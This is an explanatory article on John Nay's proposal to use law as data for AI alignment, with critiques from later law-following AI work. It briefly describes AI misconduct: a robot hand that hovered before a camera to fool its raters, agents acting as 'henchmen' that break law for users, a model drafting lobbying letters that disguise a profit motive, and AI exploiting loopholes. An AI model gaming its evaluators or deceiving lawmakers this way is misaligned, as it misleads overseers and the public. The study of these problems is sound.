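# John Nay's "Law Informs Code": using law to specify human goals and values for AI

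## The problem Nay set out to solve and his proposal to treat law as information

"Law Informs Code" is a proposal to use law as a source of goals and values for artificial intelligence. It belongs to the field of AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as the people they serve or affect want them to. John Nay proposed it in 2022 as a fellow at Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics, where lawyers and computer scientists use computational methods to study legal texts and reasoning. He restated it in *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information* (Nay, 2025), when he was founder and chief executive of Norm Ai, a company that builds AI systems for legal and regulatory compliance.

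Nay makes the full argument in *Law Informs Code*, which he posted on the preprint server arXiv on 14 September 2022. Stanford lists it as a white paper of the following day on SSRN, a repository that legal scholars use for drafts. The *Northwestern Journal of Technology and Intellectual Property* published it in spring 2023. The title plays on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's phrase "code is law", by which he meant that software governs what people can do online. Nay, conversely, is interested in how legal texts and methods can influence the behaviour of software.

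### The specification problem

Nay describes the problem in terms of reinforcement learning, a training method in which an AI system tries actions, receives scores for them and learns to favour those that score well. The reward function is the rule that assigns the scores. To specify human goals completely, a developer would need to know how good people would judge every action to be in every situation the system might meet. Each of these judgements would form a state-action-value tuple, which records a situation, an action and how good or bad that action is in that situation. Nobody can write down more than a small set of these tuples, so the developer writes a substitute reward function that covers only what the developer thought of and could measure.

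Training then optimises R without reference to V. Nay cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that a system optimising over n variables, with an objective that depends on only k of them, will often push the remaining n − k to extreme values. People may care a great deal about one of those variables. For example, a delivery robot scored only on speed and battery use would not be penalised for driving over flowerbeds.

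Nay gives the example of a robot hand being trained to grasp a ball. Its trainers judged its attempts through a camera, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. The training used the trainers' approval as a proxy for grasping, and hovering was an easier way to earn that approval. More ratings from the same camera would have rewarded the same behavior.

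Even a good reward function leaves a further gap, because training covers only a small sample of the situations a system could meet. Developers hope that it will generalise well to the rest. In *Aligning AI with Humans by Leveraging Law as Data*, a short summary of the paper, Nay compares the result to a coarse map of the territory people prefer. Once in use, the system relies on that map in situations nobody checked. Developers can add more rewards, but they will always miss some goal that matters.

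Nay uses "human-AI alignment" to mean fitting a system to the person or small group it works for, and "society-AI alignment" to mean fitting it to the interests of everyone its actions affect. Aligning a system with even one user is hard, but he considers society-AI alignment harder because the people affected disagree.

### Why law

Lawyers have long faced a version of the same difficulty, because the parties to a contract cannot foresee everything that will happen, and legislators cannot foresee every case that will fall under a statute. Legal systems cope by having some people write directives and others interpret them in circumstances the writers never imagined, then using experience with the results to guide later drafting. Many of the directives are standards, such as "drive reasonably", which people apply to each case using their judgement. Nay's central idea is that an AI system could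 learn from this practice how to apply a vague instruction in an unforeseen situation.

Nay sets three requirements for an alignment framework and argues that law meets all of them. The framework needs a developed theory of how to elicit people's values, combine them and keep the result up to date. It must be useful at every level of AI capability. People must also have tested it in practice for long enough to produce data.

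The theory Nay has in mind is democracy, which already has widely accepted procedures for finding out what people want, settling on a common position and revising it as opinion changes. He concedes that the resulting law also reflects the history of political power, and claims only that no other record of a society's values is as democratic.

Nay treats legal understanding as a capability that developers can test at any level of difficulty. In the discussion under his forum post *Learning societal values from law as part of an AGI alignment strategy*, he noted that the models of the time did poorly at reasoning about statutes and on questions from professional law. He proposed legal tests as alignment tests partly because they left a great deal of room for improvement. Much of that room has since gone. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following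 AI*, report that GPT-3.5 earned at best a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in spring 2025. Developers can now learn little from such exams about whether a strong model understands law better than a weaker one, so they need harder tests than Nay had in 2022 to meet his requirement.

On testing in practice, Nay points to the millions of contracts and legal actions that survive in digital form, often with reasons attached, and to the practising lawyers who could correct a model's mistakes. In the comments on *Aligning AI with Humans by Leveraging Legal Informatics*, a forum version of the summary, he says the United States has more than 1.3 million such lawyers. The supply of legal material is large, but its quality is less certain. The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues mentions that even briefs from the largest law firms frequently contain errors,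 and that judges often deliberately leave parts of their reasoning out of their opinions. A model trained on opinions learns how judges justify decisions, which may differ from how they reach them.

### Law as information

Most earlier research on AI and law took one of two forms, which Nay labels to distinguish them from his own project. "Law governs code" is about enforcing law on AI systems or the people behind them. "Code informs law" is about using AI in legal practice and in carrying out policy. In Nay's project, "law informs code", an AI system uses legal texts, concepts and methods of interpretation to work out what people want from it.

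Nay proposes treating law as information. A statute, contract or court opinion counts as evidence of what people want and how they express it, apart from any threat of punishment. A speeding fine, for example, deters drivers, but it also shows that a society accepts slower journeys in return for fewer deaths. The size of the fine, compared with other penalties, gives some idea of how much the society cares. An AI system could learn this even if the fine never applied to it.

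Nay takes this view of law from the legal scholar Richard McAdams, who argues that law has expressive powers that do not depend on sanctions or on whether people regard the lawmaker as legitimate. McAdams also treats enforcement as a source of information. Nay does too, so the data still include the penalties that courts impose on people, although the project does not involve penalizing AI systems.

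Nay also draws on Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., the American judge who argued in 1897 that a lawyer who studies the law is learning to predict what courts will do. This theory suits machine learning well because a model can be trained on past decisions and tested on how well it predicts unseen ones. A commenter on *Aligning AI with Humans by Leveraging Legal Informatics* suggested doing this by withholding every decision after 2021, or every decision on some topic, from the training data.

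In his replies there, Nay sketched how developers might use law in training. They could train a model on large bodies of legal text. Lawyers could rate its interpretations and arguments, as ordinary raters score a chatbot's answers. Software could also convert court opinions into records of a situation, an action and a reward, or into constraints on which actions the system may consider in a given situation. These records would supply some of the entries of V that no developer could write by hand.

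Nay's proposal requires that only human institutions make law. He defines lawmaking broadly, to include proposing bills, writing agency rules, publishing judicial opinions and systematically enforcing the law. If AI systems wrote the statutes and opinions, a model that learned from them would be learning from other models' output, and law would lose its value as evidence of what people want.

The same commenter objected to Nay's claim that law turns human values into "legible directives". Whether a directive is legible depends on the reader, the commenter argued, and people write laws for human readers. The text will not be clear to an AI system in the way Nay needs unless the system already tries to follow the spirit of the law in a way humans would recognise. Nay replied that teaching AI systems the spirit of the law was one of the main goals of the research. The reply is reasonable, but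 it makes law a large body of examples from which a system has to learn how people interpret one another, rather than a finished specification. The commenter happily endorsed this more modest version.

A reader raised a more serious objection under *Learning societal values from law as part of an AGI alignment strategy*. Nay had written that many arguments for expecting misaligned AI depend on our inability to give it a rich enough understanding of what people want. The reader called this plainly false, saying the deadly difficulty is that a system may understand perfectly well and not care. Another reader defended Nay by citing several prominent alignment papers that treat specifying human goals as an unsolved problem. He thought both problems were real and was glad that people were working on each. Both do seem real, which limits what Nay's proposal can achieve. Treating law as information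 can help specify a system's goals, but it leaves open how to make the system pursue them. The objection has grown stronger since 2022, because models have become much better at law without any special programme to align them through it.

### Learning the law and obeying it

Cullen O'Keefe, now director of research at the Institute for Law & AI, was more concerned with what an AI system does once it knows the law. He introduced "law-following AI" in forum posts in 2022. Nay gives O'Keefe's definition in a footnote: an AI system designed to comply rigorously with a defined set of human laws, on the assumption that those laws apply to it as they would to a person. Alignment research usually aims for an AI agent that does what its user intends, but O'Keefe considers this insufficient because such an agent would commit crimes if its user intended it to.

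In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) develop the idea for AI agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. They use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that breaks the law whenever doing so serves its user. Under their proposal, an agent stays loyal to its user but refuses illegal orders and does not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. The law acts as a side constraint, limiting how the agent may pursue the user's aims without adding aims of its own. They want the law to place duties directly on AI agents and to require developers to build agents that meet them, above all for agents used in government. Some officials refuse unlawful orders out of conscience or because they could face prison or a lawsuit. Using an agent that is not deterred by these penalties removes that check, and immunity rules often shield the officials who deploy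 it.

In the essay from which Nay takes the predictive theory, Holmes advised anyone who wanted to know the law and nothing else to look at it as a "bad man" would, who cares only about the consequences he can predict. O'Keefe and colleagues compare their AI henchman to this bad man. They prefer what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the internal point of view, the attitude of someone who accepts the rules as a guide to conduct. They leave open whether an AI system can hold this attitude and ask only that developers build agents that behave as if they did.

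The comparison exposes a weakness in Nay's proposal. A system could learn everything he describes about law and still not obey it. The bad man can predict the courts as well as anyone, and he uses the predictions to decide when breaking the law will benefit him. O'Keefe's proposal still depends on much of the same learning, since an agent must judge whether an action is legal before it can refuse, and the workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues suggests that it might do so by predicting how courts would rule.

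Strict obedience also causes problems, because legislators write some rules expecting officials to enforce them only occasionally, and people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. Participants at the workshop worried that agents which always comply would give such rules a force legislators never intended. Nay's approach offers a possible answer, because a model that treats enforcement as data could learn that a society cares little about a rule it rarely enforces. But advocates of law-following AI would be reluctant to give a model discretion over how much weight to give a rule, at least where the rule protects a prisoner from a guard.

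Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, writes that earlier commentators saw law as an umpire, a constraint imposed on AI from above. This description fits O'Keefe's proposal well but Nay's less well, because Nay wanted law to help an AI system work out what its user is asking for as well as what it should avoid.

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) combine both approaches in one research programme in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. The contributors include Boeglin and O'Keefe, and the paper builds partly on Nay's. They define legal alignment as designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. In the first part of the programme, AI systems obey laws whether or not those laws formally apply to software. For example, a system writing advertisements would avoid fraudulent claims, and one building a website would respect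 copyright. In the second, systems learn from law by using methods of legal interpretation when their instructions are ambiguous, as when a developer's written principles for a model include "uphold fairness" but give little detail on what fairness requires in a given case. The third part adapts legal structures, such as the rules on when an employee must go back to the employer for clarification, and cites Nay most directly.

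Kolt and colleagues are more cautious than Nay about how much law can do. Nay wants law to be the core framework for alignment, with ethics filling in where the law is prejudiced or doesn't address an issue. Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a lower bound that complements other methods, and they insist that it cannot replace the regulation of AI companies. They also point out that "follow the law" leaves a developer to decide which areas of law count, whether the system should read a statute by its words or its purpose, and how much certainty of compliance to demand. The applicable law could be, for example, that of the country where the servers are, the country where the user lives, or the country of the people the action affects, and it is unsettled whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose.

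## Contracts, legal standards and fiduciary duty as guides to what one person wants

Most requests to an AI system, such as booking a flight, answering a question or investing savings, raise no dispute over whose statutes apply. To align AI with what one person wants in such cases, Nay draws on contract law and on the duties that courts impose on trustees, lawyers and investment advisers.

### An instruction as an incomplete contract

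An incomplete contract does not say what to do in every situation that may arise. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compared such contracts with the reward functions of AI systems, and Nay takes the analogy from that paper. The ideal, which economists call a complete contingent contract, fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. It would align the agent perfectly with the person who hired it, but people can almost never write one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but the parties surely do not expect the seller to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas.

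Contracts have gaps partly because people cannot foresee everything, but also because drafting costs money and courts cannot verify some of the things that matter. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find close parallels in AI development and conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. Adding terms can make matters worse. If a school pays teachers for test scores, they may put less effort into creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so the school may do better to pay a fixed salary. Similarly, a strong reward for speed could make a self-driving car drive less considerately around other drivers.

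Human contracts work despite being incomplete because law and custom fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room and then, in use, finds a vase in its path. If it is rewarded only for carrying boxes, it will knock the vase over. A human worker hired on the same terms would walk around the vase. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she knows that it implicitly forbids breaking them, and that she may have to pay for the damage, lose work or feel ashamed if she does.

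Nay disagrees with Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield on what developers should do about this. They want AI systems that, like the worker, can read a community's norms and predict what it will condemn. They think that building in the norms of a particular community is as impossible as writing a complete contract, because the right answer changes with the setting. If the boxes hold urgent medical equipment, nobody would mind a broken vase unless the patients believe it is sacred. Nay turns instead to the tools and records of contract law. Lawyers often fill gaps in contracts with standards such as "material" and "reasonable", and he suggests that developers could train models on these standards and reuse them as building blocks in many systems.

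The two approaches overlap, since a model that predicts how courts apply "reasonable" predicts one of a community's responses. But Nay's data cover fewer of those responses. A worker who breaks a vase will usually be scolded or fired, and neither produces a court opinion for a model to learn from.

They also disagree about conflicts of interest. Human negotiators hide what they want to get a better deal, and may later calculate whether they would gain by breaking the contract. Nay expects an AI system to do neither, so he would keep the standards that fill gaps and drop the parts of contract law that deal with enforcement. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield agree that a designer and a system share a goal in principle, but they argue that each can gain at the other's expense once training has begun with a reward function that differs from what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield seem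 to be right, because the analogy starts from the premise that the reward function will differ.

### Rules and standards

Nay illustrates the weakness of rules with a speed limit of 60 miles per hour. A driver who obeys it while taking a passenger to hospital may arrive too late to save them. Whoever writes the rule could add an exception for emergencies but would still miss other cases, and listing them all takes too much work outside the simplest environments. The standard "drive reasonably" covers the hospital trip even if nobody anticipated it.

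Legislators often mix rules and standards. Nay quotes the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg on speed laws that presume driving above the limit is unsafe but let judges excuse it in a narrow range of emergencies. Many American states likewise treat any driver above a set blood alcohol level as intoxicated and leave lower levels to judgement. Nay would combine the two in AI systems as well, attaching explicit rules as ordinary code and leaving standards to the trained model.

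Even a numerical rule needs interpretation. In 2013, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits, using real speeds from a sensor in a car on an hour-long commute. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* explains that speeding looked like an easy case because the driver's intentions are irrelevant, so a program need only compare the car's speed with the limit. Yet the programs differed significantly in the number and type of citations they issued on the same data, a finding Nay (2023) quotes in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*. A programmer has to decide, for example, whether a driver who drifts above the limit three times in a minute has committed one offence or three.

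The experiment is good evidence that putting a rule into code does not make it unambiguous, but it is not evidence that standards work better. Programs written to enforce "drive reasonably" might have produced even more varied results.

Nay's case for standards also rests on how much work they take to apply. For people, rules take a lot of work to write but are easy to follow, while standards are hard to follow because nobody can be sure in advance what a court will call reasonable. He argues that AI would find standards easy to follow once trained. Training a model to understand a standard takes a lot of work, but the model can then apply it easily in situations that nobody listed. It would learn the standard from past cases and would not need a court to settle what the standard means in each new case.

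This last step is doubtful because courts give "reasonable" its meaning partly by deciding cases unlike any earlier ones, and a model given such a case can only extrapolate. Nay allows for retraining on later decisions, but courts issue decisions only after somebody sues, and nearly all existing decisions concern human conduct. Elsewhere in the paper, he argues that people could use legal standards to assess an AI system more intelligent than themselves, because judges regularly decide disputes about technologies they do not understand. This would work only if cases about AI systems reached a judge, or at least a lawyer who could predict what the judge would say.

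### Fiduciary duty

Nay considers fiduciary duty the legal standard most relevant to AI. It requires someone entrusted with another person's affairs to act with loyalty and care for that person. It applies to company directors, trustees, investment advisers, lawyers and doctors, who usually know more than the people they serve.

Nay explains the appeal of fiduciary duty through an imaginary AI financial adviser. A client first tells it to maximise her expected wealth at retirement, and it buys very risky investments. The designers then change the goal to maximising the probability that she has a minimum comfortable amount. The adviser now makes her rich on paper, with holdings she cannot sell without destroying their price. In the third version, she adds that it must serve as her fiduciary. The system can then draw on how courts have judged recent actions by alleged fiduciaries. Nay estimates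 that there are hundreds of thousands of these actions, which provide far more guidance than the client could write herself.

The third adviser behaves well, but only because Nay assumes research has already shown that models can understand and comply with such standards. The story explains what he hopes fiduciary duty would add, but it is not evidence that it would work. Loyalty to the client also would not deal with every danger he raises. He imagines the adviser betting that certain shares will fall and then causing a plane crash that affects them. The victims are not its clients, and Nay looks to public law to protect outsiders.

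A fiduciary must put another person's interests first, whereas a party to a contract may pursue its own interests, even at the other party's expense, as long as the contract allows for this. Nay compares the fiduciary's duty of care to an AI system's ability to do useful work for people, and compares the duty of loyalty to the system's faithful pursuit of their goals. He expects loyalty to matter more as systems become more capable and act more independently.

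One rule of fiduciary law shows how Nay would extract information from legal enforcement. Unless the parties agree otherwise, all gains connected with the relationship belong to the principal, the person the fiduciary serves. If a fund offers an adviser a commission for recommending it, the adviser has no right to any of the money without telling the client and getting consent. The rule therefore gives the better-informed party a reason to disclose. Nay suggests that a model trained on such standards could also learn to disclose.

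The rule works on human advisers because they want the commission. They may also fear a lawsuit or the loss of a licence, but an AI system has no savings or licence to lose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that external penalties are hard to transfer to AI. They propose an artificial counterpart to guilt, a loss the system incurs when it predicts that people would judge an action wrongful. On either approach, the system would disclose because of its training rather than fear of a penalty.

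The company that runs the system does have assets, and it would normally receive any commission. If its assistant reveals the commission on every flight it books, the company may lose money, so companies have a reason not to train assistants to do this. Nay cites the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who argues that technology companies should owe their users duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty. Such duties would put legal pressure on the company, which is able to respond to it.

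### From a court opinion to a reward

To teach fiduciary duty, Nay built a system that uses a language model to convert court opinions into the state-action-value tuples described earlier. Each step has a state, an action and a "legal reward", which is the court's view of the action as positive, negative or unsure. His main example concerns M&T Bank's 401(k) workplace retirement plan. In the first step, the bank sponsors the plan and a committee administers it (the state), the bank appoints or removes committee members (the action), and the reward is "unsure". In the second, the plan offers between 23 and 34 investment options (the state), the bank adds six expensive, poorly performing funds from Wilmington Trust, a company it has bought (the action), and the reward is "negative" for the bank. The 2023 paper continues the example for four more steps, all with negative rewards.

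Nay does not name the opinion, but his example closely matches a ruling that Judge Frank Geraci issued on 11 September 2018, down to the wording in PLANSPONSOR's article *Judge Moves Forward Some Claims in M&T Bank Proprietary Funds Suit*. The bank had asked the judge to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge decides only whether the claims could succeed if the alleged facts were true. Castro-Pagan (2018) reported in *M&T Bank Workers Advance Suit Over In-House 401(k) Investments* that Geraci dismissed the fiduciary claims against the bank because it had not acted as a fiduciary, and let the case continue against the committee.

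| Action in Nay's example | Reward for the bank | Geraci's decision in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointed or removed committee members | Unsure | This did not make the bank a fiduciary |
| Added six Wilmington funds | Negative | The workers had not, at this stage, sued too late |
| Kept savers in costlier versions of the same funds | Negative | The court would consider later whether there were good reasons |
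| Chose its own mutual funds over cheaper collective trusts | Negative | The factual disputes were "for another day" |
| Failed to review the trustees and monitor the investments (two steps) | Negative | It was too early to define the duty to monitor |

If this is the right opinion, the language model recorded the workers' accusations as the court's findings and held them against a party the judge had released. It also answered "unsure" for the one action on which he had clearly ruled. Geraci wrote that evidence might still show prudent reasons for offering the costlier funds. No trial resolved the question. According to Law360's *In re* listing for the case, a magistrate judge gave initial approval in April 2020 to a settlement of nearly $20.9 million.

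The format preserves useful details such as the order of events, who acted and what the dispute was about. It leaves out the stage of the case, the judge's reasons and the size of any penalty. A developer could add these, and the stage matters most because opinions on motions to dismiss are full of unproven allegations. A harder problem is that people usually sue over suspected betrayals, so court opinions contain few ordinary examples of a loyal adviser at work.

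One example cannot show how often the system makes such errors, but Nay chose this one as an illustration in both papers, and it would make a poor training signal. An agent rewarded on these labels would learn that a court had condemned the bank's choice of funds, when the court had not yet considered whether the choice was prudent.

### The 2023 test of language models

Nay used the same method to test how well models understood fiduciary duty. Fastcase, a legal data provider, supplied more than 18,000 opinions that mentioned a breach of the duty, issued by American federal district and state courts between 2018 and 2022. Nay kept the 1,000 that discussed it most. He used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to convert them into steps and assess its own output. He then removed the opinions for which the model's assessment did not show confidence in the output. Just over 500 remained, with a median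 of seven steps each.

Nay then gave three OpenAI models each state and action and asked them to predict the reward. He tested them only on the steps labelled positive or negative, which were about equally common, so always giving the same answer would have scored roughly 50%. He gave the models no worked examples and asked them to rate their confidence in each answer out of 100.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy when confident |
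|---|---|---|
| curie (2020) | 27% | Gave no confidence ratings |
| text-davinci-002 | 73% | 76% |
| text-davinci-003 (November 2022) | 78% | 81% |

Nay concluded that models would understand legal standards better as they improved in general. Curie's result is less odd than it looks because the models had three answers to choose from, and one of them, "unsure", was never correct on the scored steps. Choosing at random would have earned about 33%.

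The scores of the two newer models are harder to interpret. The most accurate model had also written the labels, so it may have repeated its own misreadings and been marked correct. The wording of some questions also revealed the answer. In one state from the M&T Bank example, plaintiffs accuse the fiduciaries of failing to monitor the plan's investments, and the action is that the bank "failed to monitor the Plan's investments". A model could choose "negative" from the word "failed" alone, without applying any fiduciary law. Nay reported that the models could not have memorised the answers because the labelled data were not on the internet, but news reports of at least one of the cases were online.

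Nay called the results provisional, and a team of paralegals was still checking the labels. The study had no human score for comparison. It tested whether models could predict a judgement about someone else's conduct, but not how a model would behave when managing a client's money. Nay also did not train a model on the rewards.

The scores are now out of date. The A+ grades that o3 later earned on law school exams bear out Nay's forecast that legal ability would rise with general ability, but they do not show how o3 would do on his test. A model with better legal understanding could even score worse, because a model that understood motions to dismiss should answer "unsure" to most of the M&T Bank steps, and Nay's scoring would mark those answers wrong.

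### Lawyers' feedback and the reward function

Nay proposes that lawyers rate a model's legal arguments because ordinary raters have inconsistent preferences and often fail to foresee the consequences of what they approve. His proposal relies on the principle that judging something is easier than doing it. He writes that he can tell whether someone else has done a backflip even though he cannot do one himself. Other models could help the lawyers with material too difficult for them to assess alone.

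Lawyers have biases too, but their ratings can be checked against something other than their own preferences, because a court can prove a lawyer's reading of a contract wrong. Lawyers' time is expensive, and Nay doubts that they could label enough data to train a large model. He would use their labels mainly to check models trained on much larger datasets processed by software. A lawyer would probably have caught the errors in the M&T Bank example within a few hours.

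Nay suggests several ways to build a standard into an agent once a model has learned it. Developers could use the standard to shape the reward function, so that the agent loses points in training for disloyal acts. They could also use it as a constraint that rules out some actions, or to steer which situations the agent explores while it learns. If the agent only loses points for disloyalty, a large enough profit can outweigh the penalty, so the AI financial adviser might still betray its client when the stakes were high. A constraint prevents that trade-off, but it needs a clear line between permitted and forbidden acts, which standards by design do not provide.

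Nay proposes that the developer of a personal assistant would first train a general model on fiduciary conduct in many kinds of relationship, then use ordinary human feedback to fit it to the person it serves. The feedback serves as the contract, and the fiduciary training covers what the contract leaves out. Neither paper tests this combination, and it could fail if a user's ratings reward flattery that a loyal adviser would avoid.

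### Showing understanding before deployment

Nay wants developers to demonstrate, before deploying a system, that it understands the legal standards relevant to its work. As a first step, he proposes public benchmarks and simulated environments, each for a particular standard. An AI investment adviser, for example, would face tests of fiduciary duty in investing, and a simulation could test its actions as well as its predictions.

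Nay would also hold more capable AI systems to a higher standard. In finance, a trustee who manages complicated private investments has far greater duties to investors than a company that publishes the share index their funds track. Nay compared the AI systems of 2022 to the index company and expected later ones to resemble the trustee. By that measure, the expert-level agents that O'Keefe and colleagues have in mind should meet a standard close to a trustee's.

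A benchmark for such agents would need labels from lawyers who had read the opinions and noted the stage of each case. It should also include questions whose right answer is "unsure". A human adviser who doubts whether a transaction is proper can explain the doubt to the client and ask for consent before proceeding. An AI adviser can do the same only if it recognises that the law is unsettled.

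## Legislation and other public law as a record of what society values

An AI adviser could serve its client faithfully and still harm other people. Nay expects that the world would probably become less safe if AI were successfully aligned only through contracts and fiduciary duty, because capable systems might then advance the interests of a few powerful people at everyone else's expense.

Making every system a fiduciary for all of humanity would not solve this, because some people would ask it to harm others, and people hold conflicting and changing views about how others should behave. Nay cites the researcher Seth Baum, who says a developer combining people's views must decide whose views count, how to find out what they are, and how to merge them into a single guide for the system. Baum warns that some options could have catastrophic results. Nay thinks that developers should take the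 answers from democracy rather than invent their own, and that public law records what democracies have decided.

Under Nay's proposal, the system would follow the user's instructions and use public law mostly to determine what to avoid. For example, a system managing a client's shares would pursue her financial goals but reject any trade that manipulated the market. It would learn what society values from statutes, and use court decisions to learn how to apply a general statute to particular facts. This would resemble law-following AI, but Nay also wants the system to treat each statute as evidence about the people it governs.

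### What a statute reveals

Nay takes most of his examples from McAdams and another legal scholar, Cass Sunstein. A ban on employment discrimination against gay and transgender workers suggests that many people disapprove of such discrimination. The Endangered Species Act expresses a view of how people should treat the natural world. Critics of emissions trading often object to the view it seems to express about the value of the environment, whatever its effect on pollution.

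Statutes also show which risks people accept. Legislators who ban the use of phones while driving presumably think it causes serious accidents. They let drivers talk to passengers, which can also be distracting, so a model could learn roughly how much risk a society accepts. Nay argues that a system cannot calculate this itself, because no way of weighing risks against benefits is objectively correct. Other laws, such as those on which side of the road to drive on, express no value, but a system needs to know them to avoid collisions.

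Nay argues that legislation is better evidence of what people think than opinion polls, which cover only mainstream issues, rarely exist at local level, and give different results depending on their wording and sampling. Legislators also read the polls, and they may lose their jobs if they misjudge public opinion. McAdams therefore describes legislation as "a handy aggregation of the polling data", weighted by the legislators' judgement of how reliable each poll is.

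This argument works best for laws that voters notice. A legislator who misjudges opinion on abortion may lose an election, but few voters will learn how she voted on the labelling of industrial solvents. On such obscure subjects, legislators have less to fear from voters and more reason to listen to the companies affected. These are also the subjects that polls don't cover, where a model would most need other evidence of public opinion. Nay acknowledges that interest groups influence legislation but still thinks it largely reflects what citizens believe.

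A statute's age also matters, since it can stay in force long after opinion has changed. Nay suggests that a model might treat recent laws as better evidence of current attitudes, and leaves how to weight them to future research.

### Six reasons for preferring law to ethics

Developers could try to teach ethics to an AI system instead of law. They could train it on people's moral judgements, which models could already predict fairly well in everyday situations in 2022. Nay objects that these judgements come from surveys with no public authority, and that people's intuitions are often unreliable when a decision affects groups unlike their own. Developers could otherwise build in a philosophical theory, but he gives six reasons against making this the main approach.

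Three of the reasons concern moral philosophy. It has no agreed theory precise enough to build into an AI system. It also has no accepted test of whether a theory gives the right answer in practice, so philosophers have produced little data for a model to learn from. Finally, it has no settled precedent, whereas a higher court's rulings bind the courts below it.

Nay also sees two political problems with relying on an ethical theory. Even if developers agreed on one, they would have no way to unite the public behind it. They would also have no trusted way to update it, and Nay does not want to fix today's ethics in place, because earlier generations held values that people now find abhorrent. Democracies already have accepted procedures for both tasks.

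The last reason is commercial. Companies want to avoid liability, and their executives want to stay out of prison, so they have an incentive to use systems that obey the law. A system designed to be as moral as possible might put its owner at a disadvantage.

The first five reasons are persuasive as arguments about procedure. Judges disagree about hard cases, as philosophers do, but a court still issues a decision that the parties must accept. That makes law a better basis than ethics for settling disputes between people who will never share a moral theory. The decision may still be wrong, and Nay would still use ethics to guide the choice of legal data. The commercial reason depends on enforcement, which he otherwise leaves out of his proposal. A company that does not expect to be caught has much less reason to pay for a law-abiding system.

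AI companies have since written their own principles instead. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which it uses in training. The document explains why Claude should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. It does not rely on a complete moral theory, and Anthropic can revise it, but no electorate approved it. Kolt and colleagues argue that the choice of what to include in company-written principles is often opaque and receives too little public scrutiny.

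Law has a better claim to legitimacy than Claude's constitution, but it contains little about how a machine should respond to correction, because legislators wrote most of it for people, who can't be retrained or switched off as an AI can. Under the constitution, Claude should generally put safety first when aims conflict, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI.

### The limits Nay concedes

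Nay accepts that legal data contain racial and gender biases and that some areas of law change too slowly to express current views. A model trained on old court opinions would absorb the assumptions of the judges who wrote them. He proposes giving less weight to law that leaves out the views of historically marginalised groups. This is sensible, but somebody has to decide which laws those are and how much less weight to give them. If developers decide, they will be relying on their own moral judgement, which public law was meant to replace.

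Nay also worries about partisanship. He cites Neal Devins and Allison Orr Larsen, who studied cases that American appeals courts reheard with all their judges. They found little partisan behaviour in these rehearings from the 1960s to 2017, but a sharp rise between 2018 and 2020. If governments become more polarised, Nay writes, their laws may represent citizens less well. But he also says that Congress had recently passed more bipartisan legislation than many experts expected, and calls the system "incredibly resilient". Two years of such legislation are weak evidence that the system will stay resilient for the decades that AI might rely on it.

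The article deals only with American law. Nay hopes to extend the approach to other countries, partly by looking for values that appear in many legal systems. He says democracy is becoming more common and wants it to spread, so that AI systems have more democratic law to learn from. Even if democracy is spreading, an AI system used in a dictatorship would still have to choose between the local law and the law of a country whose voters never considered the people the system affects.

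Public law contains few positive goals. It forbids fraud and assault but sets no priorities among diseases to cure, and an AI system that did nothing would break very few laws. This matters little when a user supplies the goal, but it matters more when a government asks a system to improve public health, because the system would learn from the law which methods to avoid but not what to aim for.

Loopholes could be more dangerous. Nay concedes that AI could find and aggressively exploit them, but says the problem is well known and the legal system quickly adopts solutions. But some tax loopholes have survived for decades, and legislators usually act only after somebody has used one. A capable AI system could find many at once and use them all before a legislature met.

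Nay's fuller answer is that AI should follow the spirit of the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) questions whether this avoids the difficulty of teaching a system human values. The paper discusses O'Keefe's proposal, but its argument applies to Nay's too. A system that follows the letter of the law may look for the nearest harmful action that the wording permits. One that follows the spirit has to work out what the law is for, which requires the same contested moral and social judgement that developers hoped to avoid by choosing law. Court opinions give a system many examples of that judgement, but they do not settle disagreement about what a law is for.

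### How AI could distort the law

Nay considers law useful evidence of what people want only as long as people write it. In *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, Nay (2023) tested how close AI was to influencing legislation. He gave OpenAI's text-davinci-003 the title, subjects and summary of a bill in Congress, and a company's description of its business from its annual report. He asked the model whether the bill might be relevant to the company, and had it explain its answer and rate its confidence. If it answered yes, it drafted a letter asking the bill's sponsor for changes.

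The model judged relevance correctly in 75.1% of 485 cases. Answering "no" every time would have been correct in 70.9%, only about 20 fewer cases. The model's predecessor, text-davinci-002, scored 52.2%. Nay based his conclusion on the improvement between the two models, which he expected to continue.

The letters are more revealing than the scores. One concerned a bill requiring Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, to negotiate drug prices. Writing for the drug company Alkermes, the model warmly supported the negotiations, which a drug company's lobbyist would be unlikely to do. Nay then told the model to seek changes that would increase the company's profits, while giving "broader reasons" for them. In its second letter, the model asked Medicare to take account of the cost of developing and marketing drugs, and presented this as a way to keep prices fair.

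The study shows how a company could use AI to hide its motives from a legislator, who might then mistake a commercial request for a public concern, but it did not measure whether such letters change legislation. Nay also fears that many separate lobbying systems could gradually push policy away from what citizens want without having goals of their own. He thinks they might have more effect on state and local governments, where fewer people would notice.

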